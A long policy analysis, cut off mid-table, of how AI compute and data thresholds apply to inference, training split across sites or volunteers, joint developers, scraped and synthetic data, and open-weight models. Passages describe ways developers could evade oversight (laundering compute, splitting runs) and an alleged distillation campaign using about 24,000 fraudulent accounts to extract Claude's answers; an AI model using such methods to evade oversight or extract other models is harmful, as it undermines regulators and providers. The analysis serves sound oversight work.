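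A developer that owns its cluster is harder to check, because no cloud provider holds a second set of records. Chips that count their own operations could provide those records, but the count alone wouldn't be enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a form of "laundering" in which a developer does part of the work elsewhere and brings in the results disguised as ordinary data, so the counter misses the earlier work. Its remedy is to log a digital fingerprint of the data that enters the cluster and limit how much can enter without an explanation. Scher and colleagues think secure chips of this kind would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with physical access.

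A cap should therefore release an owner from duties only if someone other than the owner can check it. A cloud company with independent customers could probably qualify now, while a developer with its own data centre could qualify only by admitting an auditor. Even if the owner is released from duties, the cluster should stay on the register, because a regulator can't check a cap on a cluster it doesn't know about.

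### What a model could do after release

Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it run longer on a problem, running it many times and keeping the best answer, or connecting it to tools such as a search engine. None of this adds to its training compute. Under the EU's recital, only activities before deployment count. However, the Commission asks providers to track compute throughout a model's life, which suggests that a provider's later training also counts, but computation from users running the model does not.

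This extra computation can make a large difference and accounts for part of o1-high's lead over GPT-4o on science questions. Users can also combine models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers connected six openly available models so that each could build on the others' answers. The combination cost less to run than GPT-4o and outperformed it on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality, although each of the six had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

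Heim and his co-authors accept that extra inference might give a smaller model advanced capabilities, but they leave it out of the threshold because it happens after the developer has finished. They would count the same techniques if a developer used them during training. Their reason is convincing when a user combines six models at home, since no developer could have predicted the result. It is weaker when the developer designed the model to use extra inference and sells that as a feature.

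Adding inference to the training total would be a mistake. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. A 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the user lets the model produce 100,000 tokens of reasoning and make 100 attempts, the answer takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much. That could make the answer far better, but it is only a five-millionth of the EU's threshold, so adding it would make no practical difference. A billion such answers would total 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but that number would mostly measure how popular the model was.

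It makes more sense to test what the model can do with a generous amount of thinking time and the tools its users are likely to have. The Commission's guidelines partly take this approach. A provider that claims its model lacks high-impact capabilities should include any information relevant to those capabilities, such as expected tool use and the length of text the model can handle. The Commission also won't accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for exempting a model with high-impact capabilities. EPA's 1978 rules similarly ignored a plant's pollution controls, until a court objected. The stricter approach is easier to defend for AI than for pollution, because users often find ways around a model's safeguards.

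If a model became dangerous mainly through heavy use, even an exact measure of its training compute would not reflect the risk. Scher and colleagues say that governments would then need to control inference as well as training, and that these controls would be more invasive. A register of clusters would at least show who had enough chips to run such a model on a large scale. Capacity rules also cover inference, which is a flaw in a rule about training but would be an advantage in this case.

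## Should work split across sites, companies or volunteers be added together?

A threshold on a model applies to all the computation that went into it, wherever the chips are, while a threshold on a cluster applies only to the chips that the law treats as one cluster. Suppose a company trains one model at sites in three states, and each site performs 4 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model under the American state laws, which set a figure for the model and don't mention location. Under a rule like the Biden order's, which covered only chips in a single data centre, the sites would be three separate clusters, and the owner would have to report a site only if it was fast enough by itself.

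A company that spreads a training run across its own sites therefore has the same duties under a model threshold as if it had used one site, but outsiders may find the run harder to notice. If the sites belong to different owners, somebody has to decide which owner has the duties.

### How training spread out

The usual way to spread a training run over several sites is data parallelism. Each site trains a full copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites then combine their changes so that all the copies match again. Developers traditionally did this after every batch of examples, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years on computers with typical home connections.

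Newer methods let each site train alone for longer between exchanges. In 2023 tests of one such method, DiLoCo, sites could process up to 500 batches before combining their changes, with only a small loss in the model's quality. Sites can also compress what they send. With these techniques, developers have trained models with tens of billions of parameters over the internet.

The loss in quality grows with the number of sites, so it matters for counting. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. Extending that trend, Epoch AI estimates that a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a run in one place to produce an equally good model. A widely spread run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP might therefore produce a model no better than a centralised run of 10^26. A provider could raise this when contesting a model's status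 in the EU, but it would make no difference in the three American states, where the threshold allows no exceptions.

### Large companies with several data centres

Large companies split training across sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, and 100 megawatts is enough for about 80,000 households. They note that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, as Google had with Gemini 1.5.

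Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines whether a company could go much further. It describes a hypothetical run that would draw 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre connects the sites. In about 100 days, the run would perform 5 × 10^28 operations, roughly 100 times as many as xAI used for Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

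Dedicated fibre is fast enough for the sites in this design to combine their changes after every batch, so they don't need the newer methods. Each batch would take about five seconds and each exchange less than a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get the power, because more sites mean more permits, more complicated engineering and more connections that can fail.

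The run would be easy to count because one company would have all the logs. The total is 500 times the American threshold, so no plausible counting error would bring it below the line. The Biden order's one-building condition would have made no difference, because by the study's figures even the smallest site would have a peak speed of about 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second, six times the order's threshold for a cluster. The condition matters more when every site is of modest size.

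### Runs on other people's chips

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run pooling chips from independent owners had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models.

Covenant-72B is a well-documented example. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Covenant AI trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, according to the architecture formula. At least 70 participants supplied the chips over the internet, and anyone could join without approval. The project expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Participants earned cryptocurrency for useful work.

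Each participant trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes. The project's software scored the submissions and used at most 20 in each round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work and the project used the work of 16.9. If the 1.1 trillion tokens include only accepted work, all the submissions together took about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The European Commission's guidelines don't mention rejected submissions of this kind. The Commission's reason for counting rejected synthetic data would also apply to submissions rejected because others were better, but hardly to those the software rejected because a participant seemed to have copied someone else's work.

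On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. This suggests that spreading out a training run can cause only a small loss in performance, although the two models also differ in their data and training methods. Clark notes in *ImportAI 449* that Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison is with a fairly old model.

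Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind, although the top of Epoch AI's range for earlier runs is slightly higher. Other headline figures are less useful for judging computation. 0G, a technology company, promotes a method that handles 107 billion parameters, but its own account describes a short proof of concept over a simulated connection. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in favour of decentralised training, reports that the developer Pluralis used thousands of mixed chips, including gaming cards, in June 2026. That run used far more devices than Covenant AI did, but its model had only 8 billion parameters.

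Donated computing can support a larger run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces an open research project that uses computing donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, and the project plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens by December, which would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

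The table compares these runs with the thresholds. It also includes two Epoch AI estimates of how large a decentralised run could get. One assumes 100 days at the peak speed of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. The other assumes AI hardware worth as much as the machines that mine Bitcoin, about $30 billion.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
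| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024), 10 billion parameters | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| Marin, as planned | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Hypothetical: Folding@home's peak speed | 2 × 10^25 | 2 times | 20% |
| Hypothetical: hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10^27 | 300 times | 30 times |
| Hypothetical: one company, 23 sites | 5 × 10^28 | 5,000 times | 500 times |

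Kryś and colleagues warn that Folding@home's speed doesn't translate directly to AI, because simulating proteins is very different work. The estimate is best read as a rough upper limit for a project of that size.

Decentralised training has already reached one of the thresholds. Covenant-72B's training compute was nearly five times the Commission's 10^23 FLOP figure for a general-purpose model, though far below the thresholds for the strictest duties. If its developer places it on the EU market, at least some of the Act's basic duties should apply.

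Whether decentralised training reaches the other thresholds soon depends on how fast it grows. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. It expects this growth to continue for three to six years at most, and doesn't expect decentralised runs to catch up with the frontier this decade. They could still cross the legal thresholds without catching up, because the thresholds are fixed. At 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10^25 in about a year and 10^26 in under two. Recent growth looks slower, since Covenant-72B took only eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. At that pace, a successor would take just under two years to pass 10^25 and a little over three to pass 10^26.

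### How worried should regulators be?

Writers on this subject use "distributed" and "decentralised" loosely. Epoch AI, for example, uses "decentralized" for both a company's 23 sites and a network of strangers. Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to call a training run distributed if a central organisation coordinates it, and decentralised if none does. This distinction is hard to apply to existing projects. Kryś and colleagues classify INTELLECT-1 as decentralised, although the company Prime Intellect organised it, and they say that no training system had become fully decentralised by the time they wrote.

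They think both kinds could help a developer avoid oversight by splitting a run across several cloud companies, so that no single company sees the whole. Decentralised training in particular could also give many more people the means to build advanced models, and a network without central control might have nobody who could shut down a dangerous model. But it might let people contribute private data to a model without handing the data over, and it could reduce the power of the largest companies. They don't say that governments should discourage decentralised training.

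Other researchers think the policy problem is still small. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the news site Transformer that the fears are overstated (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). Spreading a training run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and only about a dozen companies own enough to train a frontier model. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. A secret network of large sites would also need long fibre connections, and somebody would probably notice the construction.

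This argument is convincing for models at the frontier but weaker for the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By Epoch AI's comparison, Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times that threshold. At the price Heim assumed in 2024, a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $12.5 million, which far more than a dozen organisations can afford. A list of the largest chip owners would therefore leave out some developers that could cross the EU's threshold.

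The same article warns that reinforcement learning could make training easier to spread out, because the sites need to exchange less data. Epoch AI gives the example of INTELLECT-2, for which Prime Intellect used a network of more than 800 machines to generate practice answers. That network used four times as much computation as the central machines that updated the model, so counting only the central machines would have missed about 80% of the work. Generating answers is the easiest part of this training to spread out, and it is also the part developers can most easily leave out of an estimate.

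Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, expected compute thresholds to fail. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in about autumn 2024, he accepted them as a temporary way to get the largest companies to talk to the government but objected to using them for anything lasting. One of his examples was a rule requiring data centres to identify only customers who rent enough computing to train a large model. A customer could stay anonymous by renting less from each of several data centres.

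That objection applies to thresholds for clusters and customers. It doesn't show that a model threshold is wrong, because a model's total compute stays the same however the developer divides the work, but it does mean that enforcement can't rely on each data centre looking only at its own customers. Heim and Pilz want governments to set up a programme for cloud companies to share information, and Kryś and colleagues also think divided runs will be difficult to detect without such sharing. Ball's other arguments, about falling prices and more efficient methods, would apply even if all training happened in one building.

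Ball also wrote that nobody knew whether a run could be split between data centres with different owners. Covenant-72B has since shown that it can, at least on a small scale. Rahman concluded in 2026 that smaller, unregistered sites could weaken rules that depend on registering clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover some of these sites by treating chips that work on the same job as one cluster, but a regulator would still have to find them.

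### Whose work is added?

Under the revenue test in the state laws, a developer must include its affiliates' revenue. California's definition of an affiliate, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers both direct control and indirect control through intermediaries, and the Illinois General Assembly used the same words. The test resembles the common-control condition in air law but does not require the sites to be near each other.

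Adding together companies under common control makes sense for revenue, because a parent company can move money to the subsidiary that trains the model. Common control is a poor test for computation, which makes sense to add up only when it went into the same model. If two unrelated companies each use 6 × 10^25 FLOP on one model, the model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but a common-control test would count each company's share separately.

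The definitions of a frontier model already cover a joint run like this, since they depend on the total computing power used to train the model. The definitions of a developer are less clear. California's covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. On a narrow reading, neither partner qualifies, because each used only 6 × 10^25 operations. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* works better here because it covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, which could describe both partners. New York and Illinois also define a person to include a group acting in concert, so the partnership could be the developer. A late draft of the Illinois law, Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), also names joint ventures, syndicates and associations.

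Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider. If three universities and a company train a model together and one university manages the project, that university would normally have to add up all four members' computation and notify the Commission.

The coordinator rule gives the regulator one organisation to contact, but the members could choose a coordinator with little money and few staff. In the EU this wouldn't lower the model's status, because the compute thresholds don't depend on revenue. A similar rule would be easier to abuse in the American states that have a revenue test. Four companies with $300 million in revenue each could appoint a small non-profit as coordinator, and the project would avoid the duties of a large developer despite its members' combined revenue of $1.2 billion. A state that adopted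 the rule should therefore count the members' revenue, at least for those that contribute a substantial share of the work.

In 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Act's category for AI in areas such as hiring, education and border control. According to Mondaq's summary, the guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. So a company couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by using one system to rank job applicants and another to reject those at the bottom.

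The draft doesn't directly affect compute thresholds, since it concerns how people use finished systems and doesn't mention training. But its kind of test, which looks at what the parts do together, also makes sense for computation. Applied to training, the test would add together the computation from all sites that contribute to one model, whoever owns them, and would count the unrelated jobs of a cloud company's customers separately. It wouldn't by itself settle the problem of developers who modify a released model one after another.

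### When no company is in charge

These rules are fairly clear for today's projects. In the Marin run, the foundation donated computing, and Open Athena announced the run and the plan for the model. A donor that doesn't direct the training is in much the same position as a cloud company, so Open Athena is the obvious party to ask about the model.

If Covenant-72B had been above the thresholds, Covenant AI would have been the coordinator under the EU guidelines and the person who initiated the training under Illinois law, even though dozens of independent owners did the work. Covenant AI's team chose the design and the data, decided how the software would score each submission, and did the final fine-tuning itself. The team also changed the reward system during the run to keep participants in step, according to the project's own newsletter, Templar Research.

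Another possible candidate is Bittensor, the network on which the project ran, which is a blockchain that pays people for AI work. CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO* explains that a foundation controls the underlying chain, while the owner of each section, or "subnet", sets its rules. Covenant AI later left the network. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Covenant AI's founder accused one of Bittensor's founders of having much more control than the network's public image suggested, though nobody had independently confirmed this. Whoever is right, the dispute shows why a regulator should ask who could change the training, pay or exclude participants, and stop the run, rather than accept the word "decentralised" as proof that nobody is in charge.

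A training run with no leader would be different. Suppose someone publishes training software anonymously, and 300 strangers each contribute 4 × 10^23 FLOP on machines that coordinate directly with one another. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is easy enough to calculate if the software records the tokens. Under the state laws, the result is a frontier model, even though each volunteer did only a three-hundredth of the work.

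The volunteers might count as a group acting in concert, since they knowingly worked on the same model under the same rules. But a court could decide that acting in concert requires an agreement, and the volunteers never spoke to each other. If the group did count, it would be unclear whose revenue to include. If a university with a $2 billion budget had lent eight chips for a weekend, it would be absurd for its revenue to make the whole group a large developer.

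Making each volunteer fully responsible would also be unfair, because most of them couldn't carry out the duties. One volunteer can't write a safety framework for a model that 299 others are training, and can't stop the run by switching off their own machine. But a contributor who supplied a third of the chips would probably know what the run was for and could slow it considerably by leaving, so a law could reasonably require that person to report it.

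The best candidate is whoever started the run. Somebody has to choose the model's design and the data before the first volunteer joins, and "initiates the training of" describes that person well. But they may be anonymous or live abroad, and may have no power over the run once it begins. Writing general-purpose training software shouldn't be enough to qualify, because its author may not know who uses it or how large their models are.

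The EU AI Act would probably treat whoever releases the model as its provider. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A release, whether free or paid, counts as placing on the market only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. A group of hobbyists who publish weights outside any commercial activity might therefore include no provider.

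It is also difficult to give advance notice of a leaderless run. Even Covenant AI had to lengthen its training schedule because fewer participants joined than it had planned. A project that attracted more volunteers than expected could pass a threshold its founder never meant to reach. A coordinator can track the total and notify the regulator as the run approaches the threshold. In a leaderless run, the software could publish a running total, but no one would have a duty to send it to the regulator.

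A law could deal with most of this by assigning the duties first to whoever controls the run, then to whoever started it, and then to any large contributor who knew its purpose. If a regulator can't find any of them, it can still act against companies that offer the finished model to users. Those companies could test the model and report incidents, but by then it would be too late to protect the weights or assess the risks during training.

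## Should scraped and generated data have a threshold of their own?

A compute threshold counts data indirectly, since doubling the text used to train a model doubles the training compute. But it counts a token from a cookery blog the same as one from a medical record, and it doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text.

Repeating data can greatly increase training compute. Model G, the example in the European Commission's guidelines whose training made 164 passes through 61 billion tokens (about 10 trillion in all), has 2.6 billion parameters. The Commission puts its training compute at 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold for a general-purpose model. A single pass through the same data would have taken about 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of that threshold. Under a threshold on unique data, the count would be 61 billion tokens in both cases.

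The better number depends on what the law is for. Rereading must improve a model somewhat, or developers wouldn't pay for it, but a model usually learns less from the hundredth reading than from the first, so the compute total probably makes Model G look more capable than it is. Unique data is the more useful measure for copyright holders, who first need to know whether a work is in the dataset at all. It works less well for privacy, because a model is more likely to memorise a passage it has read many times. A unique-data threshold would treat Model G as small even though it may be more likely to repeat somebody's personal details.

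A threshold on the number of tokens processed in training would also be a poor guide to capability. The Commission's Model C has only 600 million parameters but processed 36 trillion tokens. A threshold of 10 trillion tokens would cover it but not a model with 600 billion parameters that processed 9 trillion, although the larger model's training compute (3.2 × 10^25 FLOP) would be more than three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

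### Where the law already looks at data

The EU AI Act makes dataset size relevant but sets no numerical threshold for it. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether to designate a model as a systemic-risk model. These include the quality or size of the dataset, the number of parameters, the training compute, the model's abilities and its number of users. The Commission could therefore designate a model below 10^25 FLOP partly because of its training data. This gives the Commission flexibility, but a developer can't work out in advance whether its dataset will matter.

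The Biden executive order set different compute thresholds for different kinds of training data. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. Specialised biology models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so one might help somebody design a dangerous virus even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

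The word "primarily" left a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of DNA. This takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the order would have covered it. A second developer trains a model of the same size on the same DNA plus 9 trillion tokens of ordinary text. This takes ten times as much compute, but only a tenth of the data is DNA, so the 10^26 threshold would have applied and the developer would not have had to report the model. A threshold on the amount of biological data would have treated the two models alike.

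That rule ended with the order in January 2025. The same month, the Justice Department published a rule that does set thresholds on amounts of data, including biological data, but its purpose is to protect Americans' personal information from foreign governments.

### A rule that counts people

The bulk sensitive data rule limits the data that American companies and individuals can share with six countries, including China and Russia, and with people and companies linked to them. It bans some transactions, such as certain sales of data, and restricts others. A company that makes a restricted transaction must meet federal security requirements, run a compliance programme, pay for an independent audit every year and keep records for at least ten years. White & Case (2026) say these duties are fully in force and actively enforced.

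The Sensitive Data Rule applies only above a certain volume, which depends on the type of data. Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"* lists the thresholds.

| Type of data | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomes | More than 100 people |
| Other molecular data about people, such as their proteins | More than 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images | More than 1,000 people |
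| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health | More than 10,000 people |
| Finances | More than 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as names with Social Security numbers | More than 100,000 people |

The rule still applies to data that has been encrypted or had names removed. It also covers some government-related data, such as certain location data, in any amount.

The rule also addresses splitting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bulk* section, an American company adds up all its covered transactions with the same foreign party over the previous 12 months. If it sells face images of 400 people to one Chinese buyer in January, 400 others in May and 400 more in September, the total is 1,200 and the data counts as bulk. If it sells each batch to a different, unrelated buyer, each total is only 400, which is below the threshold.

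A rule on training data could borrow several of these ideas. The thresholds reflect sensitivity, so genomes count a thousand times more heavily than identifiers. They also count people instead of records, so ten photographs of the same person don't count ten times. A threshold on unique data would need a similar way of counting.

A scraping rule, though, would need to add up everything that one developer collected from every source. A scraper collects a little from each of millions of websites, so totals for each pair of parties would nearly all be tiny. A 12-month window would also be too short, because developers keep old datasets and a model retains much of what it learned from them. It would make more sense to add up all the data that went into a model, whenever the developer collected it.

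Most scraped data would be outside the existing rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sensitive personal data* section excludes data that is lawfully available to the public in government records or widely distributed media. That exclusion makes sense for a rule about foreign governments, which can read public websites themselves, but it is less convincing for AI training, where a developer could combine millions of harmless-looking public facts. However, almost any large scrape of the web would contain names and other details of more than 100,000 people, so a law that removed the exclusion and kept the same thresholds would cover nearly every developer of language models and wouldn't help a regulator choose between them. Developers would also struggle to count the people in trillions of tokens.

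The approach therefore works much better for datasets that a developer buys or requests, such as hospital records or genomes. These datasets have an identifiable source and usually some record of how many people are in them.

### When the web fills with generated text

Scraped data includes text that models wrote and people put online. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it is difficult to tell from other public data. As more of this text appears online, the exemption will cover a growing share of what developers collect.

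The computation that the Commission's exemption leaves out may still be small. Suppose a developer scrapes 10 trillion tokens, a fifth of them written by models that use 50 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, generating those 2 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the systemic-risk threshold. But some models reason at length before they answer, and if these produced ten hidden tokens for every published one, the figure would be 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22%. The developer can't know which figure is closer, and every other developer that scraped the same pages would have to add the same computation. The exemption therefore seems right for unlabelled text.

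That reason doesn't apply to text that comes with a label. Many public datasets have descriptions naming the model that wrote them, and the European Commission expects developers to read these descriptions. Its *Guidelines* accompany the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which contains a form for developers to summarise their training data. The form suggests mentioning synthetic data when describing smaller public datasets, and it lists "synthetic data libraries" among the kinds of website a developer might scrape. But a developer that can name a dataset may not know how much computation produced it, so asking for the name is more realistic than asking for FLOP.

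Generated text causes more trouble for a threshold on unique data. Model G's developer could have had another model rewrite its 61 billion tokens 163 times in different words, instead of training on the same text 164 times. Nearly all of the resulting 10 trillion tokens would be literally unique, so the dataset would count as about 164 times as large under the threshold, but it would contain few new facts. If the rewriting model were the same size as Model G, the rewriting would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the computation used for training.

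It is also unclear whether the developer would have to report the rewritten text as synthetic. The form's section on synthetic data excludes cases where a model only cleans or enriches existing data, for example by writing descriptions of images. A rewrite that only corrects spelling probably counts as cleaning, and a new textbook based on scraped articles probably counts as synthetic data, but many projects will fall somewhere in between.

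### Answers taken from another company's model

A developer can also collect text from a competitor's model by sending it questions and training on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of doing this in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

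| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic alleges |
| --- | --- |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

The three figures are consistent with one another, adding up to about 16.5 million, but their accuracy is harder to check. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation but attributed it to Anthropic. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, account data and other technical evidence, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It didn't publish the logs or name those companies. It also says that resellers mixed the suspicious requests with those of unrelated customers, so the count depends on how well Anthropic separated them. Anthropic has a commercial interest because the three developers are its competitors, and it uses the episode to argue for restrictions on chip exports.

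Even if the account is accurate, the exchanges would add little toward any threshold based on volume. If an average exchange produced 10,000 tokens and the model used 100 billion parameters per token (Anthropic gives neither number), all 16 million exchanges would come to 160 billion tokens and 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 0.3% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If that estimate were ten times too low, the total would still be only about 3% of the threshold, split among three developers.

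Anthropic's explanation is that the requests concentrated on what Claude does best, such as writing software and using tools. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which made it work as a reward model. A small number of Claude's answers to such requests could plausibly help a competitor more than a vast amount of ordinary web text, although Anthropic doesn't measure how much the competitors' models improved.

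A threshold on the number of questions would work little better. A limit of a million would miss DeepSeek's alleged exchanges but would cover many software companies that send millions of requests to a model without training anything on the answers. It would also be easy to evade by using many accounts. If 16 million exchanges were spread evenly over 24,000 accounts, each account would have fewer than 700, which looks like ordinary use. As in the bulk data rule, adding up transactions works only if somebody knows which ones belong to the same party.

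The EU's form instead requires a provider that generates synthetic data to name any general-purpose model on the market that it used, however few answers it collected. A developer that used fraudulent accounts has an obvious reason to leave the name out, but the other model's owner could use its own logs to show that the summary was false.

### What developers have disclosed so far

Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-weight models, must publish a summary of their training data. On the form, they report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. Providers measure the data after cleaning it but before training, so repeated passes over the same text apparently don't count. Model G would therefore fall in the middle band with 61 billion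 tokens, and the summary wouldn't show the 10 trillion tokens it processed in training.

The form is more demanding about sources. A provider must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used of that type (text, images and so on), and it can't split a dataset to get under the threshold. At most 33 datasets of each type can exceed 3%. A developer that used 50 public datasets of the same type and equal size wouldn't have to name any of them and could describe them in general terms. A provider must also list the largest 10% of the websites it scraped itself, by amount of content. Smaller companies list the largest 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from copyright holders, a provider has to disclose only that it has such licences and what type of content they cover.

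For most of the first year, few providers filled in the form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, what OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published instead was very brief and fell far short of what the form requires.

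Blankvoort and his co-authors scored the five documents against 242 criteria. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest for transparency, at 93%, and Phi-4 scored lowest, at 33%. Phi-4 scored only 9% on synthetic and other data, even though synthetic data was unusually important in its training. The scores measure how well a provider completed the form, but outsiders can't check whether it listed everything because they don't have the training data.

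The number of summaries rose as the date neared when the Commission could start imposing fines. By about July, the blogger Maynard had listed eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August, when that power took effect, the research group behind the January study had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. By then it had also found summaries from Anthropic and Mistral, on pages it described as very hard to find. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later put the number at 80. Some of the increase may come from better searching, but the large companies' change of behaviour suggests the prospect of fines mattered.

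On 29 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries and hadn't joined informal talks with the Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission gave "more than thirty" as the total for requests about either safety or copyright, so it isn't certain that all of these companies lacked a summary. The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, some of the companies were Chinese, and a request doesn't mean that a company broke the law, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

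### A threshold or a duty to disclose?

California's disclosure duty applies at any size. Since January 2026, AB 2013 has required anyone who develops or substantially changes a generative AI system for the public to post a summary of its training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size and whether the developer used synthetic data. The EU duty is narrower because it applies only to general-purpose models, and so usually starts at about 10^23 FLOP.

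Disclosure avoids most of the counting problems. A developer can name a website without working out how many of its tokens are unique, and can say that it trained on another company's model without knowing how much computation the answers took. Disclosure also doesn't seem very burdensome. The good summaries in the January study came mostly from small or open projects, and *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) argues that well-funded companies should be able to do the same.

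However, a developer can comply while disclosing very little. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first Californian filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general and gave no details of particular datasets. Companies reply that their choice of data is a trade secret, and that competitors could copy their methods from a detailed list. That is a fair reason to keep the exact mix private, but a poor one for a band as wide as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which could be split into four without revealing those methods. The form could also include the number of tokens the model processed in training, next to the size of the dataset. Model G's two figures would show how much its developer had relied on repetition.

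A summary also doesn't make developers take precautions. If some data is dangerous enough to call for security measures or tests, a law has to specify which developers must carry them out. A general threshold on tokens would do this badly, since it would mostly duplicate the compute threshold and add new ways to manipulate the count. A threshold on particular kinds of data makes more sense. A developer that trains on genomes or virus sequences usually gets them from known databases, so it can count distinct records and add up everything that went into the model, without having to decide whether biology was the "primary" subject.

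Choosing the number would still be hard. A hundred genomes is a reasonable threshold for protecting people's privacy, but the danger from virus data depends more on which viruses it covers than on how many. A million sequences from harmless bacteria may matter less than a few hundred experiments on what makes one virus spread more easily. A law could name the kinds of dangerous data it covers and set no minimum amount, as the Justice Department did for government-related data.

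## Should open-weight models and later modifications count?

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can continue training it from where the developer stopped. A law has to settle whether publishing the weights relieves the developer of any duties, and whether the computation used to train the published model counts toward the total of someone who trains it further. The EU lifts a few of the original developer's duties but usually counts the original computation toward the later developer's total. The American state laws lift none, and whether anyone who trains the model further is responsible for the original computation depends on a few words in each state's definition of a developer.

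### What the EU exemption lifts

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of the EU exemption as it stood in July 2026. Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act exempt providers of free and open-source models from three duties, unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
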